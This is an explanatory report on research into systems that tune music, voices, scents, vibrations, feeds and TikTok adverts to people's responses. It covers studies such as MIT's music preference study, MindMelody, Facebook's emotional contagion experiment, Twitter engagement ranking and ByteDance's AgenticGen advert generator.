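AI tracks received 51% of the preference choices but only 34% of the effectiveness choices. The odds of choosing the AI track were about half as high for effectiveness as for preference (odds ratio 0.48, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.65), a statistically significant difference. AI's lead in preference, 156 to 132, could be due to chance.

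MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* concludes that human music works better even when listeners say they prefer AI music. This is true of the combined results for the two pairs of tracks, but not of either pair alone. For the calm pair, listeners preferred the AI track and split evenly on which track was more effective. For the upbeat pair, the human track led on both questions, but its lead was significant only on effectiveness. In both pairs, the AI track did better on preference than on effectiveness.

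The mismatch is clearer in individual choices. People called the track they preferred more effective 89% of the time when it was the human one, but only 55% of the time when it was the AI one. In the group without labels, 20 people preferred the upbeat AI track, but 13 of them judged the human one more effective. A service trained on these people's preferences would play them the AI track, even though most of them thought it was less effective.

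People can judge that a track conveys energy without feeling energetic, so the researchers also asked how strongly they felt particular emotions. Ratings for "energetic, lively" were significantly higher with the human upbeat track than with the generated one when labels were correct or absent, but not when they were swapped. Ratings for "relaxed, peaceful" did not differ between the calm tracks. Over the whole session, anxiety scores fell in 74 people and rose in 50, but these changes can't be attributed to any one track.

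Labels affected preference too. With the calm pair, 72% of people preferred the AI track when they thought a human had composed it, compared with 41% when they knew AI had. Labels did not significantly affect how effective people judged the tracks to be. A reward model trained on people's preferences could therefore learn their views about AI along with their taste in music.

Myndstream employs human composers, so it benefits from evidence in their favor. It also employed Ray Chaudhuri, supported the research through a gift to the lab, wrote the briefs and composed the human tracks. But Lecamwasam registered the hypotheses in advance and handled the data independently of the company. A bigger problem is that the study had only one AI track and one human track for each mood, so the upbeat result could be due to the quality of a single track.

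The two comparisons of AI and human music show that the music a system chooses depends on which response it is rewarded for. A system rewarded for arousal would have chosen the generated soundtracks in the Barcelona comparison, even though they did not make the experience more pleasant. A system rewarded for preference would have chosen Suno's calm track, which people did not find more relaxing than the human one.

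### MindMelody step by step

The EEG-driven music system in *MindMelody* runs as a closed loop with four steps:

1. A model estimates the listener's valence and arousal from EEG, including how they change over a few seconds.
2. A language model receives this estimate in words, along with relevant passages from about 1,000 notes on music therapy and psychology. It writes a plan that covers tempo, texture, changes in loudness and the path the listener's emotion should take.
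3. MusicGen turns the plan into ten seconds of music. A small added network also feeds the EEG estimates into the generator, so the music can follow changes in emotion within a clip.
4. The system estimates the listener's state again from new EEG and sets the next target.

The update in step 4 is

$$\tilde e = e' + \alpha\,(e^* - e')$$

Here $e'$ is the listener's estimated state after the music, $e^*$ is the target state, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the remaining distance that each clip is meant to cover. As an invented example, suppose the system is calming a tense listener in stages, from a valence of 4 and an arousal of 6 to a valence of 7 and an arousal of 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target for the next clip is 5.5 and 4.5. If the listener only reaches 5 and 5, the target for the following clip is 6 and 4.

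The team scored some results with software and others with listeners, who tried each version without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Scored by | Text prompt only | Human-selected playlist | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the music's emotion | Software | 0.142 | not tested | 0.082 |
| Match to planned loudness changes | Software | 0.41 | not tested | 0.63 |
| Naturalness (1–5) | Listeners | 3.89 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
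| Emotional match (1–5) | Listeners | 3.74 | 4.06 | 4.21 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | Listeners | 3.68 | 4.01 | 4.18 |
| Rise in valence | EEG model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The software scores show that the music matched its instructions more closely, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mood. Listeners rated the full system slightly more helpful than the playlist, though less natural. These ratings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the paper calls the study a pilot and does not give the number of listeners.

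The rise in valence is an indirect measure of mood because it comes from EEG rather than from asking people how they felt. The system's EEG model correctly distinguished high from low valence about 77% of the time on recordings from people it had not trained on. If the same model measured the rise, some of the increase may reflect errors in the model's estimates rather than a change in mood.

### Tuned music against equally good untuned music

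None of these studies compares music tuned to a listener's responses with untuned music of the same quality. In the MindMelody pilot, listeners rated the playlist as more natural than the full system's music, and the text-only music as less natural. The full system also differed from the simpler versions in its planning and controls, so we can't attribute its better scores to feedback alone. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could feed the full system another person's EEG, as the Colombian researchers recommended for their two-electrode set-up. The shop experiments have a similar limitation, since most compared music with silence.

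*BREATH* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures heart rate and breathing by radar, without touching the body. A language model uses the readings to choose a tempo, style, instruments and one of five traditional Chinese modes for the music. The team reports case studies and favourable comments from experts and other users, but no controlled test of whether the music changed how listeners felt.

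*RISE* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because the same people exercised to both adaptive and unmodified music, in a balanced order. But the system adapted the music to their activity, not their emotions. Participants said when they were about to start or stop exercising, and a researcher entered the change.

### The same words in another voice

To measure the effect of tone of voice alone, an experimenter has to keep the words fixed. Synthetic speech makes this easy because a program can read the same sentence with a different pitch, pace or pattern of pauses.

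Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, came close to doing this with 36 young Chinese adults. Participants used a mock shopping site and a question-answering service in Mandarin. A synthetic female voice spoke in a neutral, authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain style, and each style except neutral had a normal and an exaggerated version. The researchers also slightly changed the wording of the texts to suit the voices.

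The authoritative voice had the largest effects. It raised the share of shoppers who chose a target product from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%. When people chose between pieces of information, the authoritative voice raised the share who picked a false one from 22.7% to 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues report the rise to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%, but that figure is so high because the baseline is low, equivalent to one choice in 34. The rise of 59 percentage points is still very large. Some of it might come from attention rather than authority, if the target option stood out because it sounded different from the others.

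Ratings of trust and intention to buy, on a seven-point scale, changed much less and sometimes fell. An emotional voice raised intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but exaggerating the emotion removed most of the gain. An urgent voice lowered trust in answers from 4.78 to 3.85, and a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant said the friendly voice sounded too casual for the subject. The individual figures for intention to buy are not very reliable, because the neutral voice's scores ranged from 2.88 to 3.50 across the comparisons, a spread about as large as the biggest gain.

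These results suggest that a system could benefit from matching its voice to the task and the person. Participants tended to prefer authoritative voices for facts and enthusiastic ones for shopping, and preferences also differed by sex. The voices influenced participants even though they could identify the style 76% of the time when asked afterwards. But participants made their choices on a mock website without spending money, and the researchers did not measure whether the voices changed their mood.

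*The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) reports that positive and neutral tones made product recommendations more persuasive. Participants described the positive tone as comforting and sincere, and some said the calm neutral tone kept them from feeling forced into a decision. The study analysed the tone that listeners perceived, so liking a recommendation could have made the voice sound warmer, rather than the reverse.

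Voice seems to matter less in games about trust. *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* describes the investment game, in which a player receives money and can invest some of it with a partner, who may return more or less than the player put in. It cites an earlier experiment in which a cheerful voice had no detectable effect on investments compared with a neutral one. *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* found that players invested more with generous partners, but no more with partners whose voices sounded trustworthy. A trustworthy voice did not increase even the first investment, before the partner's behaviour could outweigh the voice, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect.

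These games don't contradict the research on first impressions. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review, cites evidence that pitch affects how trustworthy an artificial speaker seems. A voice can seem more trustworthy without persuading anyone to hand over more money. (Spoken arguments, in which the words do much of the persuading, come later.)

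## What can generative systems do with smell and touch?

Software can now turn a sentence into a perfume formula or a ten-second vibration. In most experiments, though, people judged whether the result matched its description, not how it made them feel. Smell is also harder to work with in practice than images or music, because every version needs real ingredients.

### Why smell is harder than images or sound

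A screen can show most colours by mixing red, green and blue light, but smell has no agreed set of primaries (Chen, Yu and colleagues, *AromaGen*, 2026). Humans have about 400 working smell receptors, compared with four for colour vision, according to Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell*.

A molecule's structure is an unreliable guide to its smell. In examples from *Hierarchies of smell*, chemists added the same small group of atoms to different molecules, and some smelled the same while others lost their smell completely. The amount matters too. In *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures*, people rated 62 odorants at various concentrations, and some that smelled weaker than others at low concentrations smelled stronger at high ones. A larger dose of a perfume may therefore change its character as well as its strength.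 Ingredients can also mask or suppress each other.

Scents linger in the air, and people's sense of smell dulls with exposure. Chen and colleagues left ten seconds between smells and gave participants a fan to clear the air. The same formula can also smell different to two people, or to one person on different days. Move the Needle's *AI is giving computers a sense of smell* (2026) lists genetics, temperature and humidity among the causes.

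### Odour maps

An odour map places molecules near each other if a model predicts that they smell alike. In the best-known one, the principal odour map, a neural network takes in a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them and predicts labels such as "floral" or "fruity". To do this, it turns each molecule into a list of numbers, which is the molecule's position on the map. *Overview of AI-Based Scent Creation* (Nakamoto and Aleixandre, 2026) reports that the network learned from about 5,000 molecules.

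According to Scent Verdict, the researchers tested the network on 400 odorants it had not seen, and its predictions were closer to a trained panel's average ratings than the median panellist's were. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the model smells better than a person, because a panellist who disagrees with the average may simply perceive the odour differently. Like TRIBE v2, which predicts a group's average brain response, the map describes a typical person and is less useful for tuning a scent to one individual.

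Odour maps made by different methods have much in common. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* reports that positions on one map predicted positions on the principal odour map with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the maps capture something real about smell, though the agreement could also come partly from similar training data. Human data are scarce, and Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference to obtain large-scale olfactory data*, note that one frequently used dataset is about 40 years old. They tried to fill the gap with language models. When they asked the models to describe odours in words, variations in wording made the results inconsistent, though refining the prompts made the descriptions more consistent.

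Most of the labels describe what something smells like, not how it makes people feel. But Nakamoto and Aleixandre cite an analysis in which the main pattern in molecules' physical properties correlated with how pleasant they smelled. A generator could therefore aim for a pleasant scent from chemistry alone, but it couldn't predict from pleasantness whether the scent will calm or excite someone.

### From a sentence to a blend

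*olBlend* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches 89 odorants and every possible pair of them, 4,005 candidates in total, for the best match to a written description. A model predicts how likely each candidate is to have each of 138 smell attributes. For pairs, it starts from the average of the two ingredients and adds corrections learned from real mixtures.

A language model then sorts the attributes in the description into three groups. For a strawberry cream cake, strawberry and cream are the main smell, sweetness is the background, and fishiness must be absent. The score for the main smell is

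$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of attribute $j$ and $n$ is the number of main attributes. Suppose one blend has probabilities of 0.8 for strawberry and 0.2 for cream, and another has 0.5 for each (these numbers are invented). The plain averages are equal, but the first blend scores −0.92 and the second −0.69, so the system prefers the blend that is likely to have both. It also rewards suitable background smells and penalises conflicting or unrelated ones. Jin and colleagues mixed five of the chosen blends, which shows that people can make the recipes but not that the results smell like their descriptions.

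In Chen and colleagues' system, a language model converts a description into proportions of 12 base odorants, and a device worn around the neck releases them in half-second puffs. They tested it on 60 blindfolded participants, who smelled a real object, such as an orange, and then three candidates: the generated version, a generated version of something else, and a different real object. Participants picked the generated version of the original object in 68% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't recognise the smell, they recognised it in about half the trials.

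The test was fairly easy, because the wrong options were unrelated smells. Everyone given mint mouthwash identified it, but only 4 of 14 people identified the cinnamon roll. Recipes from the full system did about as well as recipes by a barista, a pastry chef and a perfumer working with the same 12 odorants (71% versus 70%).

Participants could also ask for changes, such as "a little bit more grassy and less floral", which made the system a closed loop for similarity. In the 163 trials where they did so with the full system, their similarity ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.32 out of 7. Some of this gain may not be real, because participants mostly asked to revise smells they had rated low, and an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a higher one even if nothing changes. They also knew the system had tried to improve the smell, which may have raised their ratings. To separate these effects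 from real improvement, researchers could sometimes present the old blend again and call it a revision.

The study's clearest sign of emotion came from one of five people who, in a later session, could ask for any smell they liked. She asked for "Sister's hug", and the system made a sweet, floral scent. Her eyes filled with tears, and she said she felt excited, curious and homesick. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the system reliably evokes emotion. The name and her memories may have mattered more than the exact blend, and the same blend might not affect someone else.

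### Osmo's AI-designed perfumes

Osmo, a company that grew out of Google's AI research, launched an AI fragrance service called Generation in March 2025. It now offers a similar service called Osmo Studio.

For The National's *The future of fragrance*, a journalist gave Osmo's Generation the brief "niche, feminine and nostalgic". Within seconds it produced a scent called Childhood Reverie, with orange, mint and bergamot over violet, berries, peach and honey. It also gave a formula precise enough for a lab to mix. Clients received three samples, and the perfumer Christophe Laudamiel then refined the scent for sale. Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, said human perfumers are involved in everything the company sends out.

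The AI mostly speeds up writing the formula. Osmo's *Letter from the founder* says that a first sample from a conventional perfumer takes three months on average, and each revision adds months. Osmo has promised samples within 48 hours of a client's brief, according to *How AI infiltrated perfume* (2025), but it says that going from concept to finished compound takes "months, not years". AWS's *Osmo digitizes smell and cuts AI costs by 200x with Meta Llama* explains that Osmo can evaluate its models' formulas only by making the scents, so this physical step is hard to avoid.

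Osmo has since made larger claims for its technology. Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that Wiltschko considers the system as good as an average person at detecting and distinguishing smells, and comparable to a junior perfumer at creating them. Osmo also says it beat the in-house perfumers of a large consumer goods company. These claims come from the company itself and concern skill with smells, not effects on mood.

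Osmo Studio invites clients to say how they want to make people feel. But in the process it describes, the feedback comes from the client, who says what to change in the samples, and not from how wearers feel. A brand could ask for a calming perfume and approve one it likes without learning whether it calms anyone.

Large fragrance houses have AI tools too, including Givaudan's Carto and Firmenich's Scentmate. Nakamoto and Aleixandre say these rely on proprietary data and methods that academics can't use. For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to check a house's claim that it had designed a scent with emotion or brain data. They would need to know what the house measured, in how many people, and whether an equally pleasant ordinary scent had the same effect.

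### Generated vibrations

A motor in a phone or game controller can vary the strength, frequency and rhythm of a vibration. The simplest way to generate a pattern is to make the vibration's strength follow the loudness of a recording. This works well for an engine or an alarm, but it loses the harmony of a string ensemble.

In *HapticLDM*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make ten-second vibrations from text. They converted about 343,000 captioned recordings into vibrations and adapted the design of the music generator Stable Audio to learn how the captions relate to the vibrations. The model starts from random noise and refines the whole ten seconds together, which helps it keep a coherent rhythm. Thirty people rated its vibrations as more expressive than those from an earlier model that builds a vibration piece by piece (3.86 against 2.54 out of 5). Video could also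 guide a generator, but the vibration would have to line up closely with the action on screen.

Xiong and colleagues separately tested which kinds of description a vibration can convey. Twenty people rated how well vibrations from existing datasets matched a text. Some vibrations belonged to that text, and others to a similar text from the same category.

| Kind of description | Right vibration (1–5) | Wrong vibration (1–5) | Difference |
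|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3.44 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| High-arousal emotion | 3.23 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Abstract concept | 2.76 | 2.12 | 0.64 |
| Low-arousal emotion | 2.68 | 2.33 | 0.35 |

Vibrations for excited emotions matched their descriptions fairly well, but the wrong vibrations matched them fairly well too. People seem to associate a strong, fast buzz with agitation in general, rather than with shock or fear specifically. Vibrations for calm emotions matched less well, which is a problem for using phones to soothe people. The test used only a few vibrations of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. It also measured whether the vibrations fitted the descriptions, not whether people felt the emotions.

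*HapticCap* (2025) collected better data on feelings. Its 235 participants held a controller and described vibrations in several ways, including whether they felt pleasant or agitating. Xiong and colleagues removed these emotional descriptions from their training data because the descriptions recorded people's reactions rather than properties of the signal, but a system meant to change feelings would need those reactions. *Can a Machine Feel Vibrations?* (2025) proposes a neural network that predicts emotion from a vibration, which could serve as a reward model. It might work poorly for some people, though, because *Haptic Empathy* (2025) found that individuals differ in how they express and interpret emotions through vibration.

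Vibration may also be the wrong kind of touch for comfort. Hairy skin, such as on the forearm, contains nerve fibres called C-tactile afferents, which respond most strongly to gentle stroking at roughly 1 to 10 centimetres a second. People also tend to find those speeds the most pleasant. A phone's motor shakes the skin in one place and can't stroke it. A sleeve could imitate a moving hand by switching on a row of motors in turn, but whether that feels comforting would need its own test.

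### How long one feedback cycle takes

A closed loop can learn only as fast as people can experience new versions. The experiment that evolved images of frightening animals showed each person 80 images per sequence, so 80 versions is a reasonable basis for comparison. The times below cover only exposure and any necessary gap or wait for samples, so real sessions would take longer.

| Stimulus | Time for one cycle | Time for 80 versions |
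|---|---|---|
| Image, as shown by Li and colleagues | 2 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Music clip from MindMelody | 10 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Vibration from Xiong and colleagues | 10 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Blend of two to six odorants from Chen and colleagues' device | 20 to 40 seconds | 27 to 53 minutes |
| Perfume samples from Osmo | 48 hours for three | 54 days, plus postage |

Images are therefore the easiest to tune to one person. Short vibrations could be just as quick, since a phone alert, like the buzzes that raised purchases in an online shop, takes far less than ten seconds. Xiong and colleagues' model is too slow to generate them in real time, but a system could prepare many in advance. Music takes longer than the table suggests if the goal is a lasting mood, because ten seconds may be too short to produce one.

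Wearable scent could be tuned to one person in an afternoon, if their sense of smell doesn't tire first. The experts in Chen and colleagues' study took a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of smelling. Spoken feedback could shorten the process considerably, because "less floral" indicates how to change the scent, which a rating of 3 doesn't. An odour model can also rule out most recipes before anyone smells them, although it predicts what an average person would smell, not what the wearer would.

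A perfume that takes days to arrive is much better suited to tuning for a market than for one customer. Ambient scent is also hard to tune for one person, because everyone in a space such as a hotel lobby breathes the same air. Even an instant scent generator would have to be tuned to what works on most of the guests.

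## What happens when feeds and adverts learn from audience behaviour?

Social media platforms get far more feedback than perfumers do. They record what millions of people watch, skip and click, usually without asking them anything. For years they mostly used these records to choose among posts and adverts that people had made. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, now also uses such records to train a system that makes new adverts.

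### A week of altered Facebook feeds

In January 2012 Facebook changed the emotional mix of some people's feeds for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which covered 689,003 people. Software counted a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook left some of the positive posts out of one group's feeds and some of the negative posts out of another's. Control groups had a similar number of posts left out at random.

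Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only 0.1 percentage points ($d = 0.02$). The average post had about 40 words, so this is one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. Their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. (The paper gives this effect as $d = 0.001$, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 is probably a misprint.) Removing negative posts had equally small effects in the opposite direction.

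The researchers concluded that friends' emotions influence our moods, but they counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful holiday post out of tact. The researchers argue that people weren't simply copying their friends, because removing negative posts also made people use more positive words. This makes mimicry a poor explanation, but tact would produce the same pattern.

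The experiment also changed how much people wrote, which might matter more to a platform. People whose feeds had fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than the control group, and people whose feeds had fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A ranking system rewarded for getting people to post could therefore learn to keep emotional posts in the feed, regardless of how they affect anyone's mood.

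People in the experiment had consented to it only by accepting Facebook's general data policy. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

### Engagement ranking and anger

A ranking system can favour emotional posts even if nobody gives it a list of emotional words. If angry posts get more replies, a system that ranks posts by predicted replies will show more angry posts.

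Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

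The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm would make its reader angrier than a random recent one about 58% of the time. Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had correctly expected the algorithm to make people happier, but they had also expected it to make them less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms on whether users return, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back.

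Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So a feed can hold people's attention for longer while showing them political posts they like less.

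This is better evidence about feelings than Facebook's word counts, because people reported what each tweet made them feel. But they answered immediately after reading it, and rating 20 tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, with follow-ups of up to three months, in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility towards the other political side.

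When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person wanted to see, the top ten tweets were less angry and made readers happier. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of a different algorithm, which gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. With the new feed, people saw fewer toxic posts and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

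### What experiments on short video measured

Facebook's experiment and the Twitter study mostly concern text. Short videos add faces, music and movement, but experiments on them usually measure how long people watch.

In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time, and reported more self-control, but they also enjoyed it less. This suggests that personalisation can make TikTok more enjoyable as well as harder to stop using. The normal feed always came first, though, so some participants may have grown tired of TikTok or of filling in daily surveys.

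*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a longer experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid one group to turn off personalisation for four weeks and another to stop using the app. The first group used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. The second group returned to its old habits and reported worse mental health.

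The order of videos affects viewing time even when the available videos stay the same. *WatchLens* (2026) used 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. When the system recommended more videos from the category a person was already watching, people watched for longer in total than when it mixed the categories. The experiment did not measure how they felt.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that a feed can learn to encourage the behaviour its videos discourage. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a large short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and total use rose by 2.18%. Both were still higher weeks after the campaign ended.

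According to the researchers, the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign's clips, which told people to sleep, supplied the missing data. The recommender learned only that these users had watched the clips, so it showed them more celebrities.

Viewers can try to correct a feed themselves. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, found that marking TikTok videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic, but that the option was hard to find. Once they stopped giving negative feedback from their test accounts, the topic often dominated the feed again.

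TikTok ran a much larger experiment. Starting in 2021, it withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to see whether the feature reduced the time they spent on the app, according to Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*. The feature was supposed to stop the feed from repeatedly showing harmful subjects. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reports that the group without it included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok's internal review found that he had seen more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggles.

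These figures show how completely one emotional theme can fill a feed. They don't establish that the feed caused his death, because someone in distress may also seek out sad videos. TikTok denies that its tests make the platform less safe for the users involved.

### From choosing adverts to making them

Recommenders can only choose from videos that exist. In September 2026 ByteDance researchers described a system that uses clicks to improve the adverts it generates. *AgenticGen* breaks the process into six steps:

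1. An AI model reads about a product, looks at the advertiser's existing videos and chooses from more than a dozen strategies. It might replace the music, rearrange clips or generate new footage modelled on a successful advert.
2. The model writes a detailed draft, which can specify the music, stickers, selling points and order of scenes.
3. A video generator and editing software turn the draft into an advert.
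4. TikTok shows 12 versions for the same product, chosen at random for each viewer. A version counts only after at least 1,000 impressions, meaning times that TikTok has shown it.
5. A reward model learns from the versions with the highest and lowest click-through rates in each group.
6. The system trains the model from steps 1 and 2 to choose strategies and write drafts that are likely to win more clicks.

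This loop is closed but slow, because ByteDance collects many responses before each round of training. The training changes only the model that plans the adverts, not the video generator.

The random display in step 4 matters because TikTok's usual advertising system gives some videos more viewers, and different viewers, than others. Without random display, the reward model could score an advert highly just because it reached a favourable audience.

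### Learning from winners and losers

The reward model gives each advert a score $r$. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one option beats another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If advert A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the model gives A a 69% chance of getting the higher click-through rate. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.37 if A wins and 1.17 if B wins, so the model's scores change more when B wins.

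ByteDance collected a million such pairs in a month. The trained model picked the winner in 60.85% of the pairs that ByteDance had held back from training, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is a weak predictor for any single pair, but a small advantage can add up over many rounds of training.

The model uses an advert's video frames, soundtrack, story description, and sales features such as slogans. Its accuracy was 56.55% with video features alone and 58.43% with audio added. The story and the sales features, which the team added afterwards, each brought a smaller gain. The team also observed that adverts tended to perform better when their cuts fell on the beat of the music.

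The reward model can learn from non-verbal features, and the system can act on them by changing the music. But the results don't show how much the music contributed, because the audio features also included the spoken words, and the gain from audio might have been smaller if the team had added the story first.

In the final phase of training, the system writes eight drafts for the same product and turns each into a video. The reward model then scores the videos in place of an audience, and training favours the drafts with above-average scores. Like TRIBE v2, the reward model can't tailor its predictions to individual viewers.

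### The best of twelve identical adverts

Clicks are a simpler signal than the predicted brain activity some marketers use, and closer to what an advertiser wants. But they are rare, which makes them noisy.

Suppose that all 12 versions of an advert are equally good, with a true click-through rate of 1%, and that each gets 1,000 impressions. (ByteDance does not report the actual rate.) On average a version gets ten clicks, but the observed rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

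$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.00315$$

or about 0.3 percentage points. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would appear to have a rate of

$$1\% + 1.63 \times 0.315\% \approx 1.5\%$$

The worst would appear to have a rate of about 0.5%. A marketer might conclude from these results that the best version was three times as good as the worst, when the two were equally good.

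Real versions do differ, so suppose their true rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The version with the best measured result of the 12 would still appear to reach about 1.5%, but its true rate would average only about 1.05%. The apparent winner would be truly better than the apparent loser about three times in four. Even a perfect reward model would fail to match about a quarter of the results, which may partly explain why ByteDance's model was right only 61% of the time. The researchers attribute the model's errors partly to its lack of information about viewers.

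Training on a million pairs can still work, because lucky wins are spread across all sorts of adverts and mostly cancel out. But an advertiser who tests one batch and keeps the winner may just be keeping a lucky one. The advertiser would need to show each version about 163,000 times to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 1.1% from one of 1%.

### More clicks, and what they leave open

ByteDance tested the tuned system on TikTok against a version that had learned to make adverts but had not learned from clicks. Click-through rose by 2.72%. Conversion, the share of clicks that led to a result such as a purchase, rose by 2.63%. Advertiser value, which weights each conversion by the advertiser's bid for it, rose by 9.61%.

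These increases are relative, so if 10,000 impressions had produced 100 clicks before, they would now produce about 103. More clicks and more conversions per click together give about 5.4% more conversions. The 9.61% increase is larger because the extra conversions tended to come from advertisers who bid more. The researchers think those advertisers supplied better material to work with.

The test is good evidence that learning from clicks made the adverts more effective, because it measured real behaviour and compared two versions of the same system. But ByteDance gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. At a click rate of 1%, a test would need about two million impressions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise this small. TikTok can easily supply that many, but few advertisers could repeat the test.

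Introducing the untuned system also raised click-through more than tuning it did. Click-through rose by 3.48% when ByteDance first replaced its older, mostly manual process with that system.

The test did not measure what viewers felt, or harms such as purchases that people regretted or adverts that left them anxious. Higher conversion suggests that the extra clicks did not come only from misleading people, since disappointed viewers would be less likely to buy, but it doesn't show that buyers were glad they had bought.

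We also can't tell how much of the gain came from non-verbal features, because the system could change the slogans and story as well as the music and images. ByteDance could find out by keeping the script and footage fixed, letting the system change only the music, and comparing its choices with tracks picked at random. If viewers also rated their mood, the same test would show whether the winning music made them feel differently.

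### The reward model for quality

An advert can win clicks by being clickbait, so ByteDance trained a second reward model to score quality. The company's advertising experts wrote the standards, and three people judged each pair of videos against them. The team kept only the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. The second model learned to predict these judgments, and its score makes up 40% of the reward used to train the system to write drafts.

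The second model matched people's judgments 69.5% of the time but picked the advert with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. People therefore click on these adverts mostly for reasons other than what the experts call quality.

The team trained the system with each reward alone and with both together. The table shows how often the two reward models scored the resulting adverts above those from the untuned system.

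| Trained on | Wins for predicted clicks | Wins for predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding the quality score barely reduced predicted clicks and improved predicted quality. This suggests that a platform can restrain a click-trained generator without losing many clicks, but the same models guided the training and scored the results. The live test provided an independent check on clicks, but no comparable test with people checked whether the adverts contained less clickbait.

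The standards also serve the advertiser more than the viewer. They cover coherence, accuracy about the product, visual harmony, fit with TikTok's style and how strongly a video grabs attention. None covers how the viewer feels afterwards, so an honest, well-made advert that left people uneasy could score highly.

### Feeds of generated video

Other AI-generated videos reach people through ordinary feeds. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". ("Slop" commonly means low-quality AI content.) Vibes was new in October 2025, and its current status is unclear.

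A feed of AI videos tunes them to its viewers only if viewers' responses change what the generator makes next, as they do in ByteDance's advert system. If people write the prompts and the platform only ranks the results, the platform is choosing among finished videos, as any other feed does.

AI videos are already common on TikTok, according to a count by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. In *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, Constantin (2026) reports that Kapwing created a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop. This was about three times the share it found on YouTube. Kapwing also examined 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 popular categories, and children's content had the highest share of slop, at 57%.

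The headline figure comes from one account, and another might have given a very different result. Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. This definition misses AI videos that pass as real and relies on Kapwing's opinion of quality. Kapwing also benefits from the publicity a striking number brings.

Even an accurate count would not show that TikTok's algorithm favours AI videos. If most newly uploaded videos were AI-generated, a feed that picked from them at random would also be mostly AI videos. And because the account was new, the count is weak evidence of what TikTok shows people after learning their habits.

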